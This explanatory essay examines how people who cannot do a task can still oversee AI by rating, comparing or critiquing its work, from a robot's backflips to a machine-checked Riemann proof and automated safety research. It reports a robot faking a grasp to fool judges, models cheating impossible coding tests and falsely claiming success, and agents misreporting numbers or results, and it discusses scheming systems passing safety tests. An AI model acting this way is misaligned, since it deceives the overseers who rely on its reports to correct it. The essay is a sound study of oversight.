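# Overseeing AI by comment alone: what can be taught by people who cannot demonstrate the task

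## What separates commenting from demonstrating, correcting and intervening?

Developers use human judgement to train and check many AI systems. The overseer is a person who responds to what a system has done, sometimes with help from other AI systems, and the learner is the system in training. Some overseers could do the learner's task themselves, so they can show it what to do. Others can only rate an attempt, compare it with another or point out what is wrong with it, much as a diner can send back a sauce without knowing how to make one. A comment is a judgement of this kind, which does not supply the right behaviour. Comment-only oversight, in which the overseer can give nothing but comments, becomes more common as AI systems take on work beyond their overseers' skill.

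*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught backflips to Hopper, a simulated robot that is little more than one jointed leg. Even a person who can do a backflip could hardly demonstrate one for Hopper, because that would mean setting the forces at its joints many times a second. Instead, the researchers watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. They could also mark a tie or answer that they could not tell. After 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat.

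According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, Hopper meanwhile went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. So they knew, in a sense, what a backflip consists of, but they could not perform one with Hopper's leg. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported double backflips from 300 comparisons. Its scoring model could take into account how many times the robot had already turned.

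### How comparisons become a backflip

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. For Hopper, an action is a set of forces at the joints, and for a language model it is the next word or piece of a word. An attempt is what the policy produces in one run, such as a few seconds of hopping or a finished essay. A reward is a number that scores an attempt. In reinforcement learning, the learner makes many attempts, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring ones more likely.

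In supervised fine-tuning, people supply demonstrations, which are complete examples of acceptable behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce them. This requires no attempts by the policy and no scores. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much ordinary machine learning copies people in this way, with translation systems copying translators and transcription systems copying transcribers.

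Hopper had no demonstrations to copy, and the method gave it no ready-made reward. It built one from the comparisons, with three processes running side by side. Hopper's policy produced movements, at first random ones. The overseer compared clips of them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to score movements so that the clips the overseer preferred came out with higher totals, and reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards whatever the reward model scored highly. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If clips A and B have total scores R_A and R_B, then

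P(overseer prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the two totals are equal, the overseer is equally likely to choose either option. If A's total is higher by 1, the probability that the overseer chooses A is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the overseer's actual choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

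The overseer never supplies a movement in this loop. Hopper has to produce the first half-turn through its own flailing, and the comments only make that movement more frequent. The overseer also has to keep commenting. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe a system that played the video game Pong and stopped receiving comments early in training. It later reached situations nobody had commented on, the reward model overestimated their value, and the system settled into batting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

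### Seven kinds of feedback on one proof

Overseers can tell a learner more than which of two clips they prefer. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the learner writes, "Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. The result is always a prime that is not on the list, so no finite list is complete." The conclusion is true and the idea is nearly right, but the result is not always prime. The table lists the possible responses, roughly in order of how much the overseer has to supply.

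| Kind of feedback | What the overseer supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score or verdict on one attempt | "4 out of 10" |
| Comparison | A preference between attempts | "Your second draft is better than your first" |
| Critique | The place of an error, perhaps with a reason | "The result is not always prime: 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509" |
| Description | General features of good work | "A proof should justify every claim about a number it constructs" |
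| Correction | A better step at a point the learner has reached | "Write instead: the result has a prime factor, which is not on the list, because dividing by any listed prime leaves remainder 1" |
| Intervention | A halt or a takeover while the learner is working | The overseer stops the learner at "always a prime" and writes the next line |
| Demonstration | A complete piece of acceptable work | The overseer writes the whole proof on a blank page |

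People find it harder to give consistent ratings than consistent comparisons, even though ratings look simpler. The meaning of a "4" can shift from day to day, whereas in a comparison each attempt is judged against another. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that each comparison carries little information. The survey also uses "critique" for any direct verdict on a single attempt, including a bare "good" or "bad". The table uses the word more narrowly, for a comment that locates an error, which is more useful for written work.

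Descriptions are unusual because they concern a whole class of work rather than one attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a household robot. Its owner might evaluate the robot by saying they did not like how it cleaned something, instruct it to use a different cleaner, or describe the job by saying that wooden surfaces of a certain type always need a special cleaner. A description works as a comment when the overseer offers it in response to the learner's work and leaves the learner to find out what it implies, but a detailed enough description becomes a recipe.

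Corrections and interventions differ in timing. After a correction, the learner has two complete versions, its own and the better one, and can compare them. An intervention cuts the attempt short, so nobody sees how it would have ended. A demonstration does not depend on any attempt by the learner. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which simulates six kinds of feedback on the same tasks, defines a correction as a change that makes a given attempt better. By that definition, a corrected proof may still be poor, and the overseer needs to know how to repair it at only one point. The DAgger algorithm relies on local corrections of this kind, with an expert naming the right action in situations the learner has reached.

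### The dividing test

Commenting differs from demonstrating, correcting and intervening in that the overseer does not have to produce any part of the acceptable behaviour. Ratings, comparisons, critiques and descriptions all count as comments in this sense. If the task is to write a proof, a correction supplies a line of the finished proof and a demonstration supplies all of it. The distinction does not depend on effort or expertise. Finding that 59 is a factor of 30,031 can take more work than writing a correct line of a proof, but it does not supply any line of a sound proof.

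*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie et al., 2025) arranges feedback on a step-by-step solution in a similar ladder. The learner can be told whether all its steps are right, which step is the first wrong one, what that step should have been, or what all the steps should have been. The line between commenting and correcting falls between the second and third of these, since a reader who spots a gap in a proof may not know how to fill it.

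The form of feedback is a poor guide to whether it is a comment or a correction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists natural language among the kinds of feedback for which the person only observes, and observing "does not require the ability to demonstrate the task". But some verbal feedback tells the AI what to do. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) sorts verbal feedback into reports on current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for future behaviour. A suggestion that states the right next step is a correction, even though it is given in words.

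The difference between advising and demonstrating matters more for some tasks than for others. Cheng and colleagues remark that advice is "easier said than done", because a person needs remote-control equipment to steer a robot arm, while anyone can tell it to move left. An overseer who gives such advice must know the right move but need not have the skill to carry it out. With proofs, essays and computer programs, stating the right line means writing it, so this kind of advice takes the same skill as demonstration. A warning such as "Do not claim that the number is prime" remains a comment because the learner must still find a replacement, unless there are only two options and ruling one out gives away the other.

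Stopping a learner is the opposite borderline case. A bare stop has the form of an intervention, but the overseer supplies no alternative action and needs no skill at the task, just as a passenger who cannot drive can still shout "stop". A bare stop therefore counts as a comment by the dividing test, and only a takeover is beyond a comment-only overseer. The overseer does need to be present during the attempt and able to see trouble coming. Stops also teach little, and the survey treats emergency stops as a supplement, insufficient on their own for learning a reward.

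Still, the decision to intervene is informative in itself. *RLIF* (2023) presents a method that derives its reward from when an expert chooses to intervene and does not depend strongly on the expert being very good at the task. But the expert then takes the controls, and the learner also trains on the resulting data, so the result is not evidence that stopping the learner would be enough on its own.

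### Producing good work and recognising it

Behind the dividing test are two abilities that people often have together and sometimes do not.

| | Can recognise good work | Cannot reliably recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can produce it** | Every kind of feedback is available | Demonstrations are safer than comments |
| **Cannot produce it** | Comments only | Unaided, neither comments nor demonstrations are dependable |

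Hopper's overseers belong at the bottom left. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for this position, where people can "recognize" the desired behaviour without necessarily being able to demonstrate it. But much of their evidence comes from the top left, from commentators who could have done the task, at least badly. For the Atari experiments, they hired contractors to compare clips and told them to play each game for five minutes before judging it. Most experiments on comments also use people who could have done the task, which limits what they can prove about overseers without such experience.

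The top-right box is not empty, because someone can know how to play a game and still be unable to tell, from a second or two of film, who is playing well. In Q*bert, one of the Atari games, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks. With comments from real people, the learner never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

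Recognizing good work depends heavily on what the overseer can see. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges presumably knew how to pick things up, but the camera view misled them. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth. For overseers who can neither do the work nor judge it, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes using AI systems that people have already trained to help them evaluate the next one. This is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods that let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems.

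### Feedback as a choice that reveals what the overseer wants

Despite these differences, a learner can treat every kind of feedback as the same sort of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models each kind as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who tends to pick options with a higher reward. The learner needs to know what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for. The probability of a choice c is then proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two clips as the options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. In a demonstration, the options are all the things the person could have done, so the learner can compare the chosen one with every alternative at once and rule out more mistaken ideas about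 the reward. The model also covers an off switch, where pressing it means the robot stays where it is and leaving it alone means the robot carries on. If the person presses it, the learner can infer that standing still was preferable to whatever the robot was about to do.

The weakness of learning from a person's choices is that the learner often cannot see what the options were and may be wrong about them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot that watches someone choose a pack of peanuts at the supermarket. What the purchase reveals depends on what else the shopper could have bought. In the worst case, the learner is so wrong about the options that it moves towards the opposite of what the person wants.

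This error is especially likely when overseers cannot do the task. If someone tries to demonstrate a backflip with Hopper but only manages an awkward hop, a learner that assumes every movement was available will conclude that the person prefers awkward hops. A comparison avoids this error because both options are on the screen. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a learner could infer something from the kind of feedback a person chooses. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thought that stopping was the better response. This inference fails when the overseer can only comment, because correcting the robot was never an option.

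## Which tasks leave people able only to comment?

People could not demonstrate a backflip for Hopper because its one-legged body is unlike theirs. A different interface can also prevent demonstration. In other cases, the work is too fast, too long or too large for a person, the learner knows things that the overseer does not, or the task is beyond any human. The reason matters because better equipment or more time removes only some of these obstacles.

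### When the overseer lacks the body or the time

When people can't demonstrate a task because their bodies differ from the AI's, the obstacle is often the easiest to overcome, at least for a robot arm that a person can steer by remote control. Remote control would not help much with Hopper. The problem rarely arises with language models, since they and their overseers both work in text.

When a task is too fast or too large for people, they can usually still do any small part of it. A forum moderator can judge any one message but not the million that arrive in a day, and a programmer can rewrite one file of a huge program. People can demonstrate these parts, but the demonstrations leave out whatever exists only at full scale, such as keeping ten thousand files consistent. For that work, people can only point out what is wrong with the result, if they can understand it.

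### How a correct demonstration can teach guessing

A person who writes an example answer for a language model to copy may know the answer but not whether the model has already learned it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why this matters in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, reported by the news site The Decoder. Suppose the training set contains the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model has already learned that fact from ordinary text, copying the answer trains it to state facts it has learned. Suppose the set also asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered the answer, "Solo". Copying this correct answer trains the model to produce a film title without any basis for it. If the person writes a wrong answer where the model has learned the right one, copying trains the model to withhold what it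 has learned.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) works through the same argument in more detail. The argument applies to questions that the model has to answer from memory, not to summarising a text it has been given or writing a story. If the model lacks the answer, training it to copy a demonstrated answer can have two effects. It may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, because nobody can write demonstrations for every question. Or it may generalise, as its trainers want, and learn to make something up when it doesn't know the answer.

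An earlier post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, expresses the problem as a formula. Let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knows and the learner does not. The learner's best copy of the demonstrator's behaviour x is then the average

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h),

where P(h) is the probability the learner gives to each possibility. Drawing an action from this average is the same as guessing h and then acting as though the guess were a fact. Imagine a station clerk who can see the departures board and tells passengers which platform they need. Half the trains leave from platform 1 and half from platform 2. A learner that copies the clerk but cannot see the board will name each platform half the time, in the clerk's confident tone, and send half the passengers to the wrong train. It will never say that it cannot see the board, because the clerk never had to. The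 post also describes a learner that knows more than its demonstrator. It copies questions it has no need to ask and then ignores the answers, so that its decisions come out as poor as the person's.

### What comments can add, and when they fail

Reinforcement learning gets round the difficulty because the learner answers first and the score comes afterwards. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Take 1, 0 and −3 as the scores. If the learner has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

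p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is better than the 0 for abstaining only if p is above 75%. The learner therefore does best by answering when it is more than 75% sure, and the overseer never has to find out which questions those are.

But the overseer must recognise wrong answers. If they catch only half of them and mark the rest as correct, a wrong answer is worth −1 on average, and guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the learner is more than 50% sure. If they catch only a quarter, a wrong answer is worth 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so guessing scores better however unsure the learner is. Schulman made a related complaint that human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". The comparisons OpenAI was using also recorded which of two answers was better but not by how much, so they gave little help with the fine judgement of when to abstain.

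Comments alone are not enough either, because an overseer cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never says it. Schulman and Goldberg both recommend starting with some demonstrations of admitting uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do it. Goldberg also proposes having the model write its own answer and a program score it by checking whether it means the same as an answer written by a person. That person does the same work as a demonstrator, but the model receives the result as a comment on its own answer.

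The evidence for this argument is mixed. Goldberg writes that it "provably holds", which is too strong, because the harm depends on whether the model generalises or merely memorises. Commenters on the post made this objection, suggesting that training which adjusts the whole network may store the new fact along with the habit of answering. One cited InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained first on demonstrations and then on human comparisons. In OpenAI's results, the version trained on demonstrations alone made things up less often than the version trained on both. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model.

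Newer results suggest that training with rewards does not cure the problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models had been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. But the figures do not show how much demonstrations contribute to the problem. To measure that, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another with rewards, using the same questions, and compare how often each guesses.

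### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof nobody could demonstrate

In mathematics, AI has produced work that no person could have shown it how to do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Nobody could have given Claude a proof to copy, because nobody had one.

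At first, Alpöge did much more than comment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and guiding the work to the matching situation in the real problem. That guidance took a specialist's skill. Then, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested linking about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, so that the chain grows longer as X does. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and by then was in a weaker position than Hopper's overseers, who could at least see whether the robot had landed on its feet.

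What Alpöge released was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Someone who read a line every second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to get through it. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the conditions it had to meet:

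- The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that exact statement and not some similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step has to be valid. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

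Only the first condition requires people to judge any mathematics, and it concerns a short definition they wrote themselves, so nobody had to follow the proof.

People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with help from several AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. A shortened proof of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, less than 1/200 the length of the version from five days earlier. This suggests that a proof's length can be a temporary obstacle even when its ideas remain difficult.

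Lean's verdict counts as a comment by the dividing test because it rejects a faulty step without supplying a correct one. But unlike human comments, which may become unreliable when a proof is far beyond the overseer's ability, Lean's verdict stays reliable.

### Where a machine can do the checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The loss of human demonstrators may not matter much for such tasks, but it is harder to know what to do about tasks that can't be definitely tested.

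Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but that alone does not make them hard to oversee. Few people could write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily and judge ordinary writing fairly well. The worrying tasks are what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which are fuzzy and also subject to systematic flaws in human judgement.

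Work with clear right answers often includes judgment calls that are easy to miss. In one example, an AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The agent saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The code runs correctly and would pass an automatic check. But the model under test may see the file's name and learn what the test is for, which makes the result worthless. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

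### Alignment work without a checker

Much AI safety work is fuzzy, and developers hope to hand a growing share of it to AI. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps research the safety of the next. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming.

Judging such an assessment is hard partly because nobody can safely put a dangerous system where it could do serious damage and see what happens. Researchers rely on stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to decide how much these reveal. Someone also has to combine the results, which may share a weakness. Suppose the chance that a new system is scheming is 50% before testing, and the system then passes ten studies. A safe system would always pass, and a scheming one would pass each study half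 the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false a scheming system passes every time. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even if every study was carried out properly.

People can demonstrate how to write a safety assessment, but nobody has a set of assessments known to be right, and an AI that learned by copying human ones would copy their mistakes. Reviewers can still comment on a single step, for example by pointing out that two studies use the same method, but their judgment of the overall assessment is much less reliable.

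People can still demonstrate open-ended alignment research, because they do it every day. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to change gradually. At first, people choose the questions and interpret the evidence while agents run experiments. Later, the agents propose new lines of research and new measures of success, and people evaluate their reports, as a funding body does for its grants. Experts in other sciences have misjudged research badly. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted that an invisible "aether" carried light. Physicists eventually corrected that mistake through experiments, but in alignment, people might discover a mistake by releasing a dangerous system.

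Comments may also make the remaining errors harder to find, because training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may make mistakes no person would make, or rely on arguments no person can follow. Experiments are needed to show how well people judge work they could not have produced, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* contains none. It also acknowledges that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch, but predicts that this will not last.

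Honest reporting of uncertainty is easier to oversee when questions have known answers, because a program can check whether, for example, about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. A safety assessment has no known answers to check against. If a model puts the chance of a disaster at 2%, the overseer can ask for reasons and judge whether they sound sensible, but that again rewards what is convincing.

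Long agent projects, in which a system works on its own for hours or days, are harder to judge than a single answer because the overseer usually sees only a summary of the work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming records of coding tasks in which an automatic grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The grader seemed wrong based on the model's account, but a closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and that the difference mattered. peralice describes the findings, which come from a couple of days' work, as very tentative. Still, the reviewer could read code and was looking for cheating, and nearly reached the wrong verdict after a quick reading. An overseer with less time or skill may be able to comment on little more than the summary.

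### How much people can still demonstrate

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggest that human demonstrations are still useful, even after the Riemann proof. Its staff gave AI models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by the standard they apply to one another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so on these tasks a human demonstration contained something the models could neither produce nor recognise.

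An earlier round in October used slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would, its own workspace and a single attempt without human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier criteria. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit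 so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

People also still outperform AI in at least some AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

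Epoch's staff already do all the tasks in its tests, so people could demonstrate every one from the start, and the tests cannot show how many tasks are beyond human ability. The selection also favours people because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The tests do show that people can still demonstrate a good deal of valuable work, even to models of the generation that proved the Riemann hypothesis. An overseer therefore has to ask what feedback is possible for each task, and often for each part of a task. AI assistance might extend what people can demonstrate, but the table below counts only what they can do by themselves.

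| Task | Demonstrate | Check by machine | Comment | None: where no dependable feedback is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper's backflip | No | Partly, with a hand-written formula | Yes | – |
| A chart in a house style | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Code for a well-defined experiment | Yes | Mostly, with tests | Yes | Flaws that neither tests nor reviewers look for |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No, though an expert could guide the early work | Yes, in Lean | Yes, on whether the formal statement is the right one | – |
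| Admitting uncertainty | The wording, but not when to use it | Yes, for questions with known answers | Yes, if the overseer can find out the truth | Questions nobody can answer yet |
| A long agent project | Often, in parts | In parts | Yes, if someone inspects the work itself | Work too large to inspect |
| Open-ended alignment research | Yes, for now | Only progress on a defined measure | Yes, with errors | Arguments nobody can follow |
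| An overall safety assessment | Drafts, but none known to be right | No | On single steps | The final estimate |

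## How much can a comment teach compared with a demonstration?

A learner can copy a good demonstration, but after a comment it still has to find a good piece of work itself. How long that takes depends on how many possibilities each comment rules out, and on whether the learner can produce the right behaviour at all. Researchers have calculated both for simplified tasks, so we can roughly estimate how much less an overseer can teach by comment alone.

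### A learner that never sees its score

In the model of learning from language feedback that Xu and colleagues set out, the learner acts in rounds. An action can be anything from a move in a game to a complete proof. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a comment in words. Its performance is measured by regret, the total reward it misses by not taking the best action every time:

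Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − R_t), summed over T rounds.

To infer reward from comments, the learner starts with a set of hypotheses. Each one describes the task fully enough to determine how good every action is and what feedback that action would receive. For a film recommender, one hypothesis might be that the user likes recent fantasy films.

The learner then checks every hypothesis η against every comment o on an action a. Each check returns a penalty ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the three fit together. Suppose the system suggests a western from 1950 and the user replies, "Too old." The reply counts against the hypothesis that the user loves classics. It fits the fantasy hypothesis but does not prove it, because a fan of recent comedies would have said the same. Xu and colleagues compare the check to the unit tests programmers write, which can show that a program is faulty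 but not that it is correct.

### Five steps with ten options each

Their central example is a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. The learner submits all L steps at once and earns a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With S = 10 and L = 5, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The table shows how the difficulty grows under each kind of feedback, ignoring constant factors.

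| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Must the overseer know a right step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 100,000 | No |
| Place of the first error | S × L | 50 | No |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 | Yes |
| Full solution | a constant | 1 | Yes |

If the overseer says only "wrong", the learner can rule out just one solution per attempt, and it needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If the overseer says that the first error is at step 1, the learner can rule out all 10,000 solutions that begin with the same option. It can therefore get each step right before moving on to the next. This takes about 24 attempts on average and 46 at most, with nine wrong choices at each of the five steps. If the overseer instead gives the correct option for each step, five corrections are enough, however many options there are.

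Pointing to the first error, even without correcting it, helps far more than a bare verdict of right or wrong, especially in long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps with 10 options each, finding the right one by trial and error could take up to 10^20 attempts with only a verdict, but at most 200 if the first error is marked each time. However, finding the first faulty step takes more understanding than noticing that the final answer is wrong.

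The gap between such a comment and a correction depends on S, the number of options for each step. With ten options, the difference is a factor of ten. In a real proof, the options for each step include every sentence the learner might write. The learner cannot try them one at a time, so it needs a good idea of which ones are plausible.

An overseer who can mark every step does better still. Xu and colleagues give the example of a hidden string of L zeros and ones. A learner told only whether the whole string is right may have to try 2^L strings, but if every digit is marked, one attempt reveals the string, because a wrong 0 must be a 1. With ten options per step, the learner could try a new option for every unsolved step in each attempt and finish within ten attempts. This requires the overseer to judge step 4 while step 2 is still wrong, which is often impossible in a proof because later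 steps build on earlier ones.

### How many attempts can still surprise the learner

Xu and colleagues extend this kind of counting to other tasks with the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of attempts that can still surprise the learner about reward. Suppose the learner has made attempts a_1 to a_n and is considering a new one, a. Take any two hypotheses, η and η′, that the feedback so far can barely tell apart:

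Σ (E[ℓ(a_i, O, η)] − ℓ_min(a_i)) ≤ ε².

Here O is the feedback that η′ predicts for attempt a_i, ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty any hypothesis could get on that feedback, and ε is a small tolerance. If all such pairs also agree about the reward of a to within ε, the new attempt depends on the old ones, and trying it would teach little more. Otherwise it is independent. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every attempt is independent of those before it, for a tolerance of ε or more.

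In the five-step example, once the learner knows that option 7 is wrong at step 1, trying another solution that begins with option 7 teaches it nothing new, because every hypothesis that fits the feedback assigns that solution a reward of 0. That leaves at most ten informative attempts for each step, or about 50 in all.

The eluder dimension is a similar measure for a learner that sees its reward. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension is never larger than the eluder dimension if the feedback reveals the reward, so by this measure, adding an explanation to a score never makes learning harder. Feedback reveals the reward if, whenever a hypothesis gets an action's reward wrong, the feedback on that action counts against the hypothesis by an amount at least proportional to the squared error.

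Comparisons do not generally meet this condition, because "A is better than B" does not show how good either is, so the guarantee does not cover the feedback used to teach Hopper its backflip. Demonstrations do not generally meet it either, although they do in the five-step example, where everything except the solution earns 0.

The dimension can also exaggerate how hard a task is. If the overseer names the best action immediately but the other actions could have any reward, the dimension may be infinite, even though the learner only needs to take the action it was given.

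### Learning by elimination with HELiX

Xu and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. It takes its first action at random and then repeats these steps:

1. Work out each hypothesis's average penalty on all the feedback so far, and discard those that fit clearly worse than the best one.
2. Look for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis, and take it if there is one.
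3. If there is none, find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the action that would earn it.
4. Receive a comment on the action and start again.

If the learner acts on its most optimistic hypothesis, it earns a high reward when the hypothesis is true, and otherwise the comment may show that it is false. The learner also looks for an action that all its hypotheses agree is best. Once it finds one, it knows enough to act well and stops exploring, even if it still doesn't know what the other actions are worth.

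Apart from smaller factors, the regret of HELiX over T rounds is at most proportional to

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

where N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. When the penalty is a squared error of a suitable kind, the bound grows only as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. Reducing d from 50 to 5, as a correction does in the five-step example, lowers the bound by a factor of about three.

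Because a language model cannot list every possible hypothesis, the practical version of HELiX has it write several, propose the best action for each and score every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 20-turn games of Battleship and Minesweeper. HELiX scored higher than a version of the model that wrote one hypothesis and acted on it, and the gap was especially large in Minesweeper. But the games themselves supplied accurate feedback on hits, misses and mines, so the experiment does not show how HELiX copes with a confused overseer.

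### When the overseer does not understand the task

The guarantee for HELiX requires the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers, and it depends on three further assumptions. One is that the learner can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis. This is trivial when the task is to find a hidden solution, but someone with a full description of a new system would still have to judge whether a safety assessment of it is good. Xu and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge. If its scores are wrong by up to δ, the bound on regret rises by up to 2δ in every round. With δ = 0.05, the increase over 1,000 rounds is up to 100, a tenth of all the reward available. An overseer who does not understand the task will have trouble noticing such errors.

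HELiX also needs comments it can interpret, meaning that it can check whether a comment fits a hypothesis. "The first error is in line 12" is clear enough, but "Something in the middle feels off" is so vague that it rules out almost no hypotheses. An overseer with a weak grasp of the task may be unable to comment more precisely than that.

Such an overseer is most likely to break the assumption that feedback is unbiased, meaning that for every action, the true hypothesis fits the feedback on average at least as well as any other. Random slips do little harm because they average out. If an overseer gives the wrong verdict one time in ten at random, asking three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 3%. But asking again does not help with a misunderstanding. An overseer who mistakes the right option at step 3 for an error will object to it every time, and the learner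 will discard the true solution.

Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the true hypothesis fits slightly worse than it should, by an average penalty of up to Δ. The regret bound then gains a term that grows with every round, in proportion to √Δ. Since √0.01 is 0.1, a 1% mismatch could reduce the reward in each round by about a tenth of the maximum, ignoring constants.

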